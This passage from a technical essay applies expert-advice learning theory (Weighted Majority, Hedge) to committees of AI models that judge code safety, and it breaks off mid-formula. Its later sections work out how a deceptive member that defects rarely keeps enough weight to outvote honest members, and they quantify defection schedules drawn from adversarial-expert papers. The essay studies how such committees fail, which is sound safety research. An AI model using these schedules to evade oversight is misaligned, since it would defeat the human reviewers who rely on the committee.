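# Committee guarantees when every AI model sometimes errs or defects

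## What does a committee bound promise, and what changes when no member is always right?

Prediction with expert advice is a branch of learning theory that studies how to combine several predictors when nobody knows in advance which are good. The predictors, or members, might be weather models, human forecasters, or AI models that judge whether a proposed change to a program is safe to run. A committee is the members together with a rule that combines their answers into one, and a committee bound is a theorem that limits how many mistakes the committee can make. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) set out to design a "master algorithm" that does not err much more often than the best algorithm in a pool, without knowing beforehand which one that is.

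Their bounds assume nothing about probability and hold for inputs and correct answers in any order, including the worst order for the committee. This makes them attractive for AI safety, because statistical guarantees usually require future inputs to resemble past ones, and an adversary has an incentive to make them differ. The worst-case bounds instead depend on an assumption about the members, so their value depends on whether real members can satisfy it.

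### The protocol

A run consists of T rounds with N members. In each round, an input arrives, every member answers, the committee combines the answers, and the correct answer is revealed. When there are two possible answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe", a wrong answer adds 1 to the loss and a right one adds 0, so the total loss is the number of mistakes.

Versions of the protocol differ in when the committee learns the correct answer. In the classical version, the committee learns it after every round. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) lets the learner say "I don't know" and reveals the correct answer only when it does. Each abstention therefore amounts to a query to a trusted source, such as a human reviewer. A wrong answer makes the whole run a failure, so only the number of queries is left to count. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and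 Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) also allows abstentions but reveals the correct answer in every round. This difference in feedback matters once members start to fail.

### Eight members, one of them always right

The simplest results need the realizable assumption, which is that some member is never wrong over the whole sequence, though the committee does not know which one. A committee of N = 8 members follows the majority of those that have not yet erred and discards each member at its first error. Littlestone and Warmuth discuss this rule as the Halving Algorithm.

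Each time the committee errs, at least half of the surviving members gave the wrong answer, and all of those are removed. Starting from eight members, one mistake therefore leaves at most four, a second at most two, and a third only one. The perfect member is never removed, so the count cannot fall below one and a fourth mistake is impossible. The limit is log₂ 8 = 3, or log₂ N for a committee of N members. A committee of 1,024 errs at most ten times, however many rounds it runs. Aleksandrs Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) treats this proof as the template for later ones, which define a quantity that measures the members' remaining credibility, show that every committee mistake shrinks it by a constant factor, and show that a good member keeps it above some floor.

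No deterministic rule can guarantee fewer than three mistakes. Suppose each of the eight members has a different string of three binary digits and answers round j with its jth digit. If the truth is always the opposite of the committee's answer, then after three rounds the committee has erred three times and exactly one member has been right every time. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz explain in *Agnostic Online Learning* that randomizing the committee's answers lowers this bound by at most a factor of two, because any rule makes 1.5 mistakes on average in this example if the true digits are fair coin flips.

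Three mistakes may be too many if any one of them can do serious damage. The committee can instead answer only when all surviving members agree. When they disagree, it queries for the correct answer and discards every member that was wrong. The perfect member is never discarded, so a unanimous answer is always correct and the committee makes no mistakes. Each query removes at least one member, and at most seven of the eight can be removed, so the committee makes at most N − 1 = 7 queries. Li and colleagues prove this bound for what they call the enumeration algorithm.

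With eight members, the gap between the worst cases is small, at seven queries against three mistakes, but with 1,024 members it is 1,023 queries against ten mistakes. The two rules reach their worst cases under different patterns of disagreement. If eight members split four to four, then two to two, then one to one, the majority rule may err three times and the query rule asks three times. If instead a single member dissents and is wrong in each of seven rounds, the query rule asks seven times, while the majority is right every time, except perhaps in the final one-to-one tie. The query rule has to ask even when only one member dissents, because that member might be the perfect one.

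*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) puts both rules on one scale, with no abstentions at one end and no mistakes at the other. Zhang and Chaudhuri give a bound of (k + 1)·N^(1/(k+1)) abstentions for a learner that may make k mistakes, where N is the number of members. For 1,000 members, allowing one mistake cuts the worst case from 999 abstentions to about 63, and allowing two cuts it to 30. These guarantees still require a member that is always right.

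### When every member errs

Suppose there are eight good members and 1,000 rounds, and each member errs exactly once, on a different input. The first errs in round 100, the second in round 200, and so on up to the eighth in round 800.

Under the majority rule, the vote in round 100 goes seven to one. The committee is right, and the dissenter is permanently removed. By round 700, only two members remain and they disagree, so the committee may err. In round 800, the last member errs, so the committee does too, and no member is left to answer the remaining 200 inputs. Littlestone and Warmuth identify this defect in the Halving Algorithm, which eventually eliminates the whole pool if no function in it fits all the data.

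Yet at least seven of the original eight members were right in every round, so a plain majority vote that never discarded anyone would have made no mistakes. The problem is the rule that discards a member for one error in 1,000 rounds.

The query rule's failure is harder to detect. The committee queries seven times between rounds 100 and 700, after which only one member remains. With no one left to disagree, the committee never queries again, and in round 800 it outputs the survivor's error as a unanimous answer. This error goes undetected if the truth is revealed only after a query. If the truth is revealed every round, the committee discards the survivor and is left empty. With more than two possible answers, a single query can also empty the committee, because the remaining members may disagree and all be wrong. Li and colleagues interpret an empty pool as evidence that the target was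 never in it, meaning that the realizable assumption was false.

Neither rule favours an honest survivor. Suppose seven of the eight members are honest but each makes one accidental mistake, while the eighth is deceptive and has so far answered everything correctly. The query rule discards the seven honest members one by one and leaves every later decision to the eighth, with no further checks.

An obvious fix is to reduce a member's weight after an error instead of discarding the member, as Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted voting does. The guarantee has to change whichever fix is used.

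### Regret and the error budget

If every member errs on the same input, no way of weighing their answers will reveal it. Without a perfect member there is accordingly no fixed limit on the committee's mistakes, and the theory falls back on a comparison. Regret is the committee's total loss minus the best member's total loss:

Regret = (committee's mistakes in T rounds) − (fewest mistakes by any one member in those T rounds)

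The agnostic setting drops the realizable assumption and states guarantees in terms of this difference, called regret. Ben-David and colleagues say the name refers to how sorry the learner is, in hindsight, not to have followed the best hypothesis. A useful bound guarantees that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so regret per round tends to zero. Regret can also be negative. In the run above, the best member erred once and the plain majority never did, so regret was −1.

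A committee can have low regret and still make many mistakes. If the best member errs 200 times in 10,000 rounds and the committee errs 250 times, the regret is 50, or half a percent of the rounds. That may be a good result by the standards of the theory, but it is reassuring only if 200 errors would be acceptable from the best member. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* warns that when the environment reacts to the algorithm's choices, the best option may itself depend on those choices. Regret then compares the committee with the member that has the best observed record, which may not match how any member would have behaved in sole charge. This is a serious problem if a member behaves differently when its answers carry more influence.

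An absolute limit is possible again if we assume an error budget ℓ, an upper limit on the best member's mistakes over the whole sequence. In *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) call a sequence k-realizable when some member errs on it at most k times, so k corresponds to ℓ and k = 0 is the realizable case. Zhang and Chaudhuri call the same idea the "l-bias assumption". Filmus and colleagues show that the committee need not know the budget in advance, because it can start with a guess and double it as needed.

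The doubling cannot keep the error budget small. A member that errs once in 1,000 rounds makes ten errors in 10,000 rounds and a thousand in a million. A fixed ℓ over an unlimited deployment is therefore a strong assumption, because it requires that the best member eventually stop making mistakes.

### Why safety needs the agnostic case

Some safety proposals start from the realizable assumption. Michael Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) presents a system that learns to imitate a human demonstrator and asks for help when plausible models of the demonstrator disagree. This is meant to limit what a mesa-optimizer, a learned model with objectives of its own, could accomplish. The proof requires the true model of the demonstrator to be among the candidates with positive prior weight, which is equivalent to assuming that one committee member is always right.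 The first commenter wanted a bound that depended less on the prior weight of the true model, and suspected that finding one would also mean moving to the non-realizable setting.

Developers cannot certify by testing that a trained AI model will never err as a committee member. A model that errs independently on each test with probability 1 in 10,000 has a (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%, chance of passing 10,000 tests without an error. More tests lower the error rate that could go undetected, but no finite number lowers it to zero. This calculation also overstates how reliable testing is, because it assumes that errors occur at random and at the same rate in testing and in use.

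A deceptive member breaks that assumption on purpose. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, alignment researcher Evan Hubinger describes a model that performs well in training so that it will be kept and can pursue a different goal later. During training, its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a model whose goal is actually to help. Hubinger argues that continued learning after deployment does not change this, because training can be defined as the whole period before the model first has the chance to take a catastrophic action that feedback could not correct in time. Until then the two models perform alike, so a committee that sets weights by track record would have to give them the same weight.

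This conceptual argument shows that good behaviour is weak evidence against deception, but it leaves open how often training produces deceptive models. Hubinger says this depends on the inductive biases of machine learning, meaning which of several equally well-performing models training tends to find, and that these biases are poorly understood. A committee bound for safety still has to allow for deceptive models, because a record of good behaviour alone cannot rule them out.

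### Three failures with the same count

Suppose three members review 10,000 code changes and each makes ten mistakes. The first is honest and misjudged ten difficult changes. The second is partly benign, meaning it is safe on everything except code in one rarely used language, and ten of the changes were in that language. The third is deceptive and defected on the ten changes where a false "safe" would do the most damage. Each has a total loss of 10, so all three count equally when regret is calculated.

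The ten mistakes support quite different predictions about the next 10,000 changes in each case. The honest member will probably keep erring at about the same rate while the work stays similar, and members with other weaknesses can outvote it. The partly benign member's count mainly reflects how common the rare language was, so if that language becomes ten times as common, its failures should also rise tenfold. The deceptive member chose how many mistakes to make and may choose a different number next time.

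The boundaries are not always sharp. Hubinger mentions language models that reproduce a common human programming bug even though, in some sense, they could write the correct function. He classes this as dishonesty but not as deceptive alignment, because the model has no ulterior plan. Such a model best fits the partly benign case, since its failures depend on the kind of input. But "partly benign" describes only how reliably a member is safe, not its motive, so a deceptive member that rarely defects may look exactly like a partly benign one from the outside.

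Without a perfect member, two questions remain. One is whether a committee whose members are all only partly benign can still offer a meaningful degree of safety, and under what conditions. The other is how a member that rarely defects keeps enough weight for its defections to matter.

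## How many mistakes does a weighted committee make when its best member also errs?

Littlestone and Warmuth call their weighted voting rule the Weighted Majority algorithm. Every member starts with weight 1. In each round, the committee adds up the weights behind each answer and gives the answer with the larger total. After learning the correct answer, it multiplies the weight of every member that was wrong by a fixed penalty factor β between 0 and 1, and leaves the other weights unchanged. Setting β to 0 gives the Halving Algorithm. With β = 1/2, a member's weight falls to 1/8 after three errors and never reaches zero.

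In the earlier run in which eight members each erred once, Weighted Majority with β = 1/2 gets every round right. Even in round 800, when the last member errs, its wrong answer has a weight of 1, while the other seven members have a weight of 1/2 each, or 3.5 in total.

### The bound and its proof

The proof tracks the total weight of all members, which starts at N and never rises. Suppose the committee errs. Members with at least half of the total weight must have given the wrong answer, and with β = 1/2 they lose half of that weight. The total therefore falls by at least a quarter, so after M committee mistakes it is at most N·(3/4)^M. The best member, with m mistakes, has a weight of exactly (1/2)^m. One member's weight cannot exceed the total, so

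(1/2)^m ≤ N·(3/4)^M

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives −m ≤ log₂ N − M·log₂(4/3). Since log₂(4/3) is about 0.415, this rearranges to

M ≤ 2.41·(m + log₂ N)

Blum gives this short version of the proof in *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning* and states the bound for every point in the run, with m as the fewest mistakes any member has made so far.

If a committee has ten members and the best one errs in 1% of 10,000 rounds, then m = 100 and the bound is 2.41 × (100 + 3.32), or about 249 mistakes. The best member's own mistakes account for 241 of these. The size of the committee hardly matters, since a thousand members would raise the bound only to 265.

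Additional good members hardly lower the bound either. Littlestone and Warmuth show that if k members each make at most m mistakes, log₂(N/k) replaces log₂ N in the bound. If all ten members err at most 100 times each, the bound is still 241, although following any one of them throughout would give at most 100. If the members erred independently, a majority vote would do far better. The theorem does not assume independence, because it must also hold when their errors fall in the worst possible rounds.

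### Randomizing the vote

A committee can remove most of this multiplier by picking its answer at random, with each answer's probability equal to its share of the total weight. If "unsafe" has 30% of the weight, the committee answers "unsafe" with probability 0.3.

Let F be the share of weight behind the wrong answer in a given round. The committee errs with probability F, so its expected number of mistakes is the sum of F over all rounds. The penalty removes a fraction (1 − β)F of the total weight in that round. Comparing the best member's weight with the total, as before, and using the fact that 1 − x ≤ e^(−x), gives

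β^m ≤ N·exp(−(1 − β)·(expected mistakes))

and taking natural logarithms gives

expected mistakes ≤ (m·ln(1/β) + ln N) / (1 − β)

With β = 1/2, a random vote reduces the multiplier on the best member's mistakes from 2.41 to 1.39. The improvement comes from near-ties. When 51% of the weight is behind the wrong answer, a majority vote is certain to err, while a random vote errs only about half the time. The total weight falls by only about a quarter in either case.

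*A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) extends this rule beyond right and wrong answers and calls the result Hedge. A member's loss in each round can be any number from 0 to 1, and Hedge multiplies the member's weight by β raised to that loss. The same bound holds, with total losses in place of mistake counts. Losses of very different sizes also fit the theorem once they are rescaled to this range, but they raise a separate safety problem.

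A random vote can do worse than a majority vote. If nine members of equal weight are right and one is wrong, the majority vote is certain to be right, while the random vote errs one time in ten. The random vote has the better guarantee only because the worst case consists of near-ties.

### What the learning rate does

The penalty factor fixes how strongly the committee reacts to an error. Textbooks usually describe this with a learning rate η = ln(1/β), so a high learning rate means a harsh penalty. For a majority vote with general β, an error leaves at most a fraction (1 + β)/2 of the total weight, and Littlestone and Warmuth's bound becomes (m·ln(1/β) + ln N)/ln(2/(1 + β)). In the example with ten members and m = 100, the two rules have these bounds:

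| Penalty factor β | Majority vote | Random vote (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 389 | 258 |
| 0.50 | 249 | 143 |
| 0.75 | 233 | 124 |
| 0.82 | 235 | 123 |
| 0.95 | 294 | 149 |
| 0.99 | 660 | 331 |

A harsh penalty makes the committee overreact to errors that reveal little about who is better, while a mild one lets bad members keep their influence for too long. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) separates the two effects by writing β = 1 − ε. For ε below 1/2, the random vote's bound is at most (1 + ε)m + (ln N)/ε. The first term grows with ε and the second shrinks.

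With any fixed learning rate, a weighted committee can make more mistakes than its best member by a constant factor. Suppose member A errs in odd rounds and B in even rounds, each mistake multiplies a member's weight by β = 1/2, and the committee follows a member picked at random in proportion to weight. In round 1 the weights are equal, so the committee errs with probability 1/2. A's weight then halves, which leaves B with two thirds of the total when it errs in round 2. B's weight then halves too, and the cycle repeats with equal weights. Every two rounds, each member makes one mistake and the committee makes 7/6 on average, because B has more weight than A whenever B errs. This 17% excess persists however long the run. With β = 0.9 it is 2.6%.

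If the best member errs at the same 1% rate over a deployment of a million rounds, m rises to 10,000. The factor β = 0.82, which was close to ideal for m = 100, then gives a bound of about 11,040 mistakes, while a milder penalty chosen for the longer run gives about 10,220.

No rule avoids the trade-off between the two terms. Freund and Schapire prove that if a rule guarantees a loss of at most c·m + a·ln N for every N and every sequence, then for each β either c or a is at least as large as Hedge's constant, which is ln(1/β)/(1 − β) for c and 1/(1 − β) for a.

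### Tuned bounds

If the committee knows m roughly, it can choose β so that the excess over m grows only with the square root of m. Freund and Schapire set β = 1/(1 + x), where x = √(2 ln N / m), and use the inequality ln(1/β) ≤ (1 − β²)/(2β). Putting this into the random vote's bound gives

m·(1 + β)/(2β) + (ln N)/(1 − β) = m·(1 + x/2) + (ln N)·(1 + 1/x)

The terms m·x/2 and (ln N)/x both equal √(m ln N / 2), so the whole comes to

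expected mistakes ≤ m + √(2m ln N) + ln N

This is called a small-loss bound because the regret is small whenever the best member's loss is small. In the example, the bound is 100 + 21.5 + 2.3, or about 124 mistakes, so the regret is at most 24, compared with 149 for the majority vote with β = 1/2.

If we know only an upper limit ℓ on the best member's errors, we can tune β to ℓ instead, which replaces m by ℓ under the square root. If we cautiously set the limit at 400 and the best member errs 100 times, the bound rises to about 145. If we don't know a limit, repeatedly guessing and doubling ℓ gives a bound of the same form with larger constants, as Blum explains.

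A second tuned bound uses only the number of rounds. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, implies that the logarithm of the total weight changes by at most −ηF + η²/8 in each round. Summing over T rounds and comparing with the best member's log-weight of −ηm gives

expected mistakes ≤ m + (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The best choice, η = √(8 ln N / T), makes the regret at most √(T ln N / 2). For ten members and 10,000 rounds, that is 107, so the guarantee is 207 mistakes, compared with 124 under the small-loss bound. The bound based on T is better only when the best member errs in more than about a quarter of all rounds. A member that bad would be useless for most safety purposes, so the small-loss bound is the relevant one here.

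### How much better could another rule do?

An adversary can always force a deterministic committee to make at least twice as many mistakes as its best member. Hazan's proof needs only two members, one that always answers "safe" and one that always answers "unsafe". Because the committee is deterministic, the adversary can predict its answer in each round and make the opposite answer correct. After 200 rounds the committee has made 200 mistakes. Exactly one member was wrong in each round, so the two members made 200 mistakes between them, and the better one made at most 100.

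An adversary can force slightly more mistakes from a larger committee. With eight members that have never erred, it first splits them four to four and then two to two, making the committee wrong each time. It then sets the two remaining perfect members against each other for 201 rounds, in which one of them errs at most 100 times. The committee makes 203 mistakes in total, and adding two more members does not prevent this. Filmus and colleagues describe an improved deterministic rule, called binomial weights, that guarantees at most about 220 mistakes in the ten-member example. The best possible deterministic guarantee is therefore between 203 and about 220, so Weighted Majority's 249 leaves little room for improvement.

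The doubling is serious if the best member is mediocre. Filmus and colleagues point out that a deterministic guarantee of a 50% error rate is worthless, since coin tosses achieve it, whereas the corresponding randomized guarantee of 25% still has value.

Randomized rules also have limits. Suppose the correct answers and all the members' answers are independent fair coin tosses. Any committee then makes T/2 mistakes on average. Each member also averages T/2, with a standard deviation of √T/2, but the best of N members does better by luck. For large N and T, it makes about √(T ln N / 2) fewer mistakes than average, or √(2 ln N) standard deviations. This matches the upper bound, so regret of order √(T ln N) is unavoidable in the worst case. With ten members and 10,000 rounds, the best member makes about 77 fewer mistakes than average, so every rule has an average regret of about 77 on these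 sequences, compared with the upper bound of 107.

That worst case has a best member that is wrong nearly half the time. For a reliable best member, Filmus and colleagues show that the optimal regret is of order √(k log N) + log N when the best member errs at most k times, the same form as the small-loss bound. For two members they have an exact formula for the optimal expected number of mistakes:

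k + (k + 1/2)·C(2k, k)/4^k

Here C(2k, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 2k. With k = 0 the formula gives half a mistake, the average from one coin toss between two members when one is perfect. With k = 100 it gives 105.7. A committee of ten can consist of copies of two members, so no rule for ten members can guarantee fewer than 105.7 mistakes. Hedge guarantees at most about 123.

Scoring by squared error can remove the growth with T, but it does not improve the guarantee on mistakes. *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning*, by van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi, gives a rule for predictions between −1 and 1. Its regret in squared error is at most 32 ln N for runs of any length, and is negative when its predictions differ enough from the best member's. But a member that answers only −1 or 1 has a squared error of 4 for each mistake, while a committee prediction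 on the wrong side of zero may have a squared error of only 1. The rule therefore guarantees only that the committee makes at most 4m mistakes plus a constant, which is worse than Weighted Majority's guarantee.

### Trusted members and changing conditions

Members can start with unequal weights. If a member starts with a share p of the total weight, ln(1/p) replaces ln N in the comparison with that member. Suppose the committee gives half of the initial weight to one trusted member and divides the rest equally among the other nine. With β = 0.82 and m = 100, the bound is about 114 if the trusted member is the best and 126 if another member is, compared with 123 for equal weights. Misplaced trust raises the bound only slightly in this example because the initial weight affects the bound only through its logarithm.

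*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) aims for stronger protection. Its algorithm, COMPASS-Hedge, keeps regret over T rounds to order log² T relative to one designated baseline and to order √(T log N), up to logarithmic factors, relative to the best member. The advantage appears only in very long runs, since at 10,000 rounds (ln T)² is already 85 before any constant factor, while plain Hedge's worst-case regret is 107. The proof also assumes that the environment's total reaction to the committee's past choices grows no faster than √T, and a deceptive member has no reason to respect that limit.

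The best member may also change during a run, for instance when the work moves to a new programming language. Littlestone and Warmuth handle this by setting a minimum weight, so that a member with a poor record can recover quickly. With ten members, β = 1/2 and a minimum of about 1% of an equal share, the committee makes at most about 27 + 2.47m mistakes in each period, where m is the number of mistakes the best member for that period makes during it. The committee does not need to know when the periods begin. But a member with a record of harmful answers recovers just as quickly.

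### Members that adapt to the committee

These proofs use only the weights and the list of members that erred in each round, so an accidental error and a defection have the same effect. The guarantees also hold if members coordinate or study the committee's history before choosing their answers.

Woodruff, Zhang and Zhou describe the adaptive case as a game in *On Robust Streaming for Learning with Experts*. In each round, an adversary who has seen all of the committee's past outputs chooses every member's answer and the correct answer. The committee then draws fresh random numbers and responds. Deterministic rules automatically keep their guarantees in this game. The randomized version of Weighted Majority and its relatives also keep theirs, because the inequality for the total weight holds in each round regardless of what happened before. Freund and Schapire even let the losses depend on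 the weights that the committee is about to use.

The current random draw, however, must stay hidden until all answers are fixed. Suppose the committee follows one of its ten members, picked at random in each of 10,000 rounds, and a member's answer can depend on whether it was picked. If only the picked member errs in each round, the committee is wrong all 10,000 times. Those mistakes are divided among ten members, so the best member made at most 1,000. A randomized committee therefore has to collect every member's answer before the draw, and a system that saves money by calling only the selected model loses the guarantee.

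Some algorithms save memory by following a small random pool of members at a time. These can also fail, because an adversary who learns which members are in the pool can make just those members err. When Woodruff and colleagues tested such an algorithm against an adversary that could see its internal state, the algorithm made between 1.98 and 3.29 times as many mistakes as a deterministic one that went through the members in a fixed order.

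Randomized bounds limit the average number of mistakes, so a single run can have more. Freedman's inequality bounds how far a sum of dependent random events strays from its expected value. In the example, where the expected number of mistakes is at most 124, it gives at most about a 1% chance of more than 160. This holds even against adaptive members, as long as the best member makes at most 100 mistakes in every possible run.

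Adaptation weakens the comparison with the best member because that member's record may depend on the committee's own answers. Suppose all members always answer correctly if the committee's first answer is "safe", but all err in every second round if it is "unsafe". A committee that starts with "unsafe" makes about T/2 mistakes over T rounds, but so does every member, so the committee's regret is zero. Policy regret instead compares the committee's mistakes with those it would have made by following a fixed alternative from the start. Hu and colleagues cite a known result that policy regret can grow in proportion to T against a fully adaptive adversary.

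### When the mistakes fall

A bound of 249 mistakes in 10,000 rounds is an average error rate of 2.5%, but the mistakes need not be spread out. In the construction for deterministic committees, all 203 mistakes fall in the first 203 rounds, and the committee can be right in the remaining 9,797. Randomizing does not prevent such clusters. Filmus and colleagues found that an adversary can force the worst case against a randomized committee in twice as many rounds as the optimal number of mistakes, up to smaller terms.

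Blum's version of the bound limits the committee's running total of mistakes. Weighted Majority with β = 1/2 makes at most eight mistakes while at least one of the ten members still has a perfect record. The limit then rises by 2.41 for each mistake made by the best member so far. The theorem does not restrict which rounds or inputs the committee gets wrong within that limit.

The proof can also start partway through a run. If a member then has a share p of the total weight and makes m′ further mistakes, the committee makes at most 2.41·(m′ + log₂(1/p)) further mistakes. A reliable member with a small share therefore gives little immediate protection. Suppose the leader of a two-member committee has made 20 fewer mistakes than the other member, whose share is then about one in a million. If the leader starts to err in every round while the other is always right, the committee makes 20 mistakes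 in a row before the two weights are equal.

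## How does a member that defects rarely keep its weight?

Under Weighted Majority with β = 1/2, an honest member with h errors has a weight of (1/2)^h and a deceptive member with d defections has a weight of (1/2)^d, so

(deceptive member's weight) / (honest member's weight) = 2^(h − d)

The fewer mistakes a member has made, the more weight it has, whether those mistakes were accidents or defections. A deceptive member that never errs by accident can therefore defect as often as an honest member errs and still have as much weight.

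Some defections reduce a deceptive member's relative weight even less than this suggests. If it defects on an input that the honest member also gets wrong, h and d both rise by one and the ratio of their weights stays the same. The count d includes only the defections that the committee later recognises as mistakes. Suppose a deceptive member calls a harmful code change safe, and the human reviewer whose answer the committee treats as correct also misses the problem. The committee then halves the weight of every honest member that objected, so the deceptive member's weight grows relative to theirs.

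### Ten errors buy seven defections

Suppose nine honest members and one deceptive member judge 1,000 inputs. Each honest member errs ten times, no two of them in the same round, and the deceptive member answers everything correctly. The committee makes no mistakes. At the end, each honest member has a weight of 1/1,024, or about 0.0088 for all nine combined. The deceptive member still has a weight of 1, which is 99.1% of the total.

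Suppose the deceptive member now starts to defect, while the honest members are always right. The committee follows the deceptive member as long as that member's weight exceeds 0.0088. The weight is 1/64, or 0.0156, before the seventh defection and 1/128, or 0.0078, before the eighth. The committee therefore gives the wrong answer seven times in a row, even though nine of its ten members are right. A random vote hardly helps, since it would make 6.2 mistakes on average in those seven rounds.

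The committee's mistakes are still within the bound from the previous section. The deceptive member is still the best member, with seven mistakes against ten for each honest member, so the bound allows 2.41 × (7 + log₂ 10), or about 25 mistakes. The committee has made seven, the same number as its best member, so its regret is zero. Weighting by record protects a committee in which most members are bad, but here it gives control to the only bad one. An unweighted majority vote would have made no mistakes, because the honest members never err together.

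After the seventh defection, the deceptive member only has to wait until each honest member has erred once more. It then has 2^(11 − 7) = 16 times the weight of each honest member, which is enough to outvote all nine once. If honest members err in 1% of rounds, the committee will follow about one defection every 100 rounds for as long as it runs.

With β = 1/2 and n honest members that have made h errors each, a deceptive member with d errors wins the vote if d < h − log₂ n. For other penalty factors, ln n / ln(1/β) replaces log₂ n. This term is about 11.1 for β = 0.82, which was close to ideal for the ten-member committee in the previous section, so the deceptive member can't win a single vote after ten errors per honest member. After 10,000 rounds and 100 errors per honest member, it can win 89 votes in a row, compared with 97 for β = 1/2. A milder penalty delays the first successful defection,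 but in the long run each additional error per honest member still allows one more defection.

The minimum weight that Littlestone and Warmuth introduced for changing conditions limits how many times in a row a member can defect and still win the vote. With ten members, β = 1/2 and a minimum of 1% of an equal share, penalties cannot push a member's share much below 0.05% of the total. The nine honest members together keep at least 0.45%, so the deceptive member can have at most about 221 times their combined weight. Each defection halves its weight, so it can win at most eight votes in a row, however long its perfect record. It can then rebuild its lead and defect again, so the minimum limits the length of each run of winning defections but not the number of runs.

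### The Bayesian price of a defection

When members give probabilities instead of plain answers, a mistake can be large or small. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) gives a member's weight under Hedge as its prior weight times e^(−ηL), where L is its total loss so far. If η = 1 and the loss in each round is −ln p, where p is the probability the member gave to the correct answer, then its weight is its prior weight multiplied by the values of p from every round so far. This is Bayes' rule, and the committee's prediction is a Bayesian mixture, the weighted average of its members' probabilities.

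A deceptive member can offset a rare defection by giving the truth a slightly higher probability than an honest member does in ordinary rounds. Suppose it gives the truth 0.999 in those rounds, while the honest member always gives it 0.99. The ratio of the deceptive member's weight to the honest member's then grows by a factor of 0.999/0.99 per ordinary round, which adds 0.00905 to the ratio's natural logarithm. A confident defection, with a probability of only 0.001 on the truth, divides the ratio by 0.99/0.001 = 990 and subtracts 6.90 from the logarithm. Since 6.90/0.00905 is about 762, the deceptive member can defect this way about once every 760 rounds without losing weight relative to the honest member.

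In a committee with nine such honest members and equal prior weights, the deceptive member has 99% of the weight after about 750 rounds. If it then defects, the committee gives the truth a probability of about 1%. The defection cuts the deceptive member's share to about 9%, slightly below the 10% it started with, and about 760 more rounds of good predictions bring it back to 99%.

A deceptive member can defect much more often and still keep its weight when honest members make errors too. The honest members in this example never put most of their probability on a wrong answer. If an honest member instead gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.99 and that answer is wrong in one round out of 100, it is perfectly calibrated, but its average loss per round rises from 0.010 to 0.056. The deceptive member can then defect about every 125 rounds.

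A member also loses less weight by defecting if it is less confident in the wrong answer. Suppose the committee outputs whichever of two answers has the higher probability. A member with 99% of the weight can make it choose the wrong one by giving the truth 0.49, which brings the committee's probability for the truth to 0.495. The member then needs only about 78 rounds of good predictions to regain the weight it lost to honest members that always give the truth 0.99. If the committee calls an input safe only when it gives "safe" a probability of at least 95%, the member needs about 350 rounds to recover from causing a false "safe". A Bayesian mixture sharply reduces the weight of a member that is extremely confident in a wrong answer, and removes it permanently if the member gives the truth zero probability, but a deceptive member doesn't need to be that confident to mislead the committee.

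### Plans fixed in advance

These examples assume a particular pattern of defections. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) analyses what the best pattern could achieve in a committee of one honest and one deceptive member. The honest member is right with probability μ in each round, independently of everything else. The deceptive member knows μ, the committee's rule and the correct answer, but must respond without seeing the honest member's current answer. Both start with equal weight, and the penalty factor β is fixed.

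The committee's loss in a round is the share of weight behind the wrong answer, as in a random vote. The deceptive member tries to maximize the total loss. For comparison, the honest member alone would have an average loss of 1 − μ.

If the deceptive member has to fix all its answers before the run, it cannot raise the long-run average loss above 1 − μ. Etesami and colleagues prove that the total loss over T rounds is at most (1 − μ)T plus a term of order √(T ln T). Defecting in every round already causes a loss of at least (1 − μ)T, so this simple plan is nearly optimal.

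Etesami and colleagues conclude that the weighting rule is not very robust, since a naive attacker can do almost as much damage as a sophisticated one. The result can also be read more favourably, because the naive attacker does little damage. With β = 1/2, the share of the weight held by a member that always defects falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on, one step each time the honest member is right. These shares add up to about 1.26, so constant defection adds at most about 1.26 mistakes to those the honest member would have made alone.

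Other fixed plans have the same average but concentrate the mistakes. Let μ = 0.9, and suppose the deceptive member answers correctly for 900 rounds and then defects for 100. The honest member errs about 90 times in the first phase, which gives the deceptive member a lead of about 90. In the second phase, the lead shrinks only when the honest member is right, in about 90 of the 100 rounds. The deceptive member therefore stays ahead almost until the end, and the committee makes about 100 mistakes in 1,000 rounds. The honest member alone would also have made about 100 mistakes, but spread over the whole run.

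The same balance holds for any μ. After μT truthful rounds, the deceptive member's lead is about μ(1 − μ)T. Each defection reduces the lead by μ on average, so it lasts for (1 − μ)T defections, which is exactly the number of rounds left.

The best fixed plan in short runs mixes correct answers with defections. Etesami and colleagues propose a "ratio policy" that does this. For μ = 0.9, it repeats one defection and nine correct answers through the first half of the run, then defects in every round of the second half. In their simulations of runs of 10 to 26 rounds, plans of this type came very close to the best fixed plan and sometimes matched it.

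The assumption that the deceptive member knows every correct answer is strong. Etesami and colleagues show that a member with no information about the correct answers can do no better than toss a fair coin in each round, so it soon loses its weight. A real deceptive model would fall between these extremes. In the 2021 journal version, they suggest interpreting their theoretical model as a cautious attacker that defects only when it knows the answer and otherwise copies the honest member. Copying is safe because a shared mistake leaves the relative weights unchanged. Such a member needs to reliably know the answers only for the inputs it intends to exploit.

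The model also has only one honest member. In simulations with four honest members that were each right half the time, the deceptive member caused about the same loss as in a two-member committee where it also started with 20% of the weight. The losses matched less closely when the honest members' accuracies ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. These simulations measured the share of weight behind the wrong answer, so they do not show how much a majority vote among accurate, independent members would reduce the damage.

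### Plans that react to the honest member

A deceptive member that can adjust its plan during the run does better. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, analysed this case for the same committee. Let ρ be the deceptive member's share of the weight, and let g(ρ) be its share after a defection in a round where the honest member was right:

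g(ρ) = βρ / (βρ + 1 − ρ)

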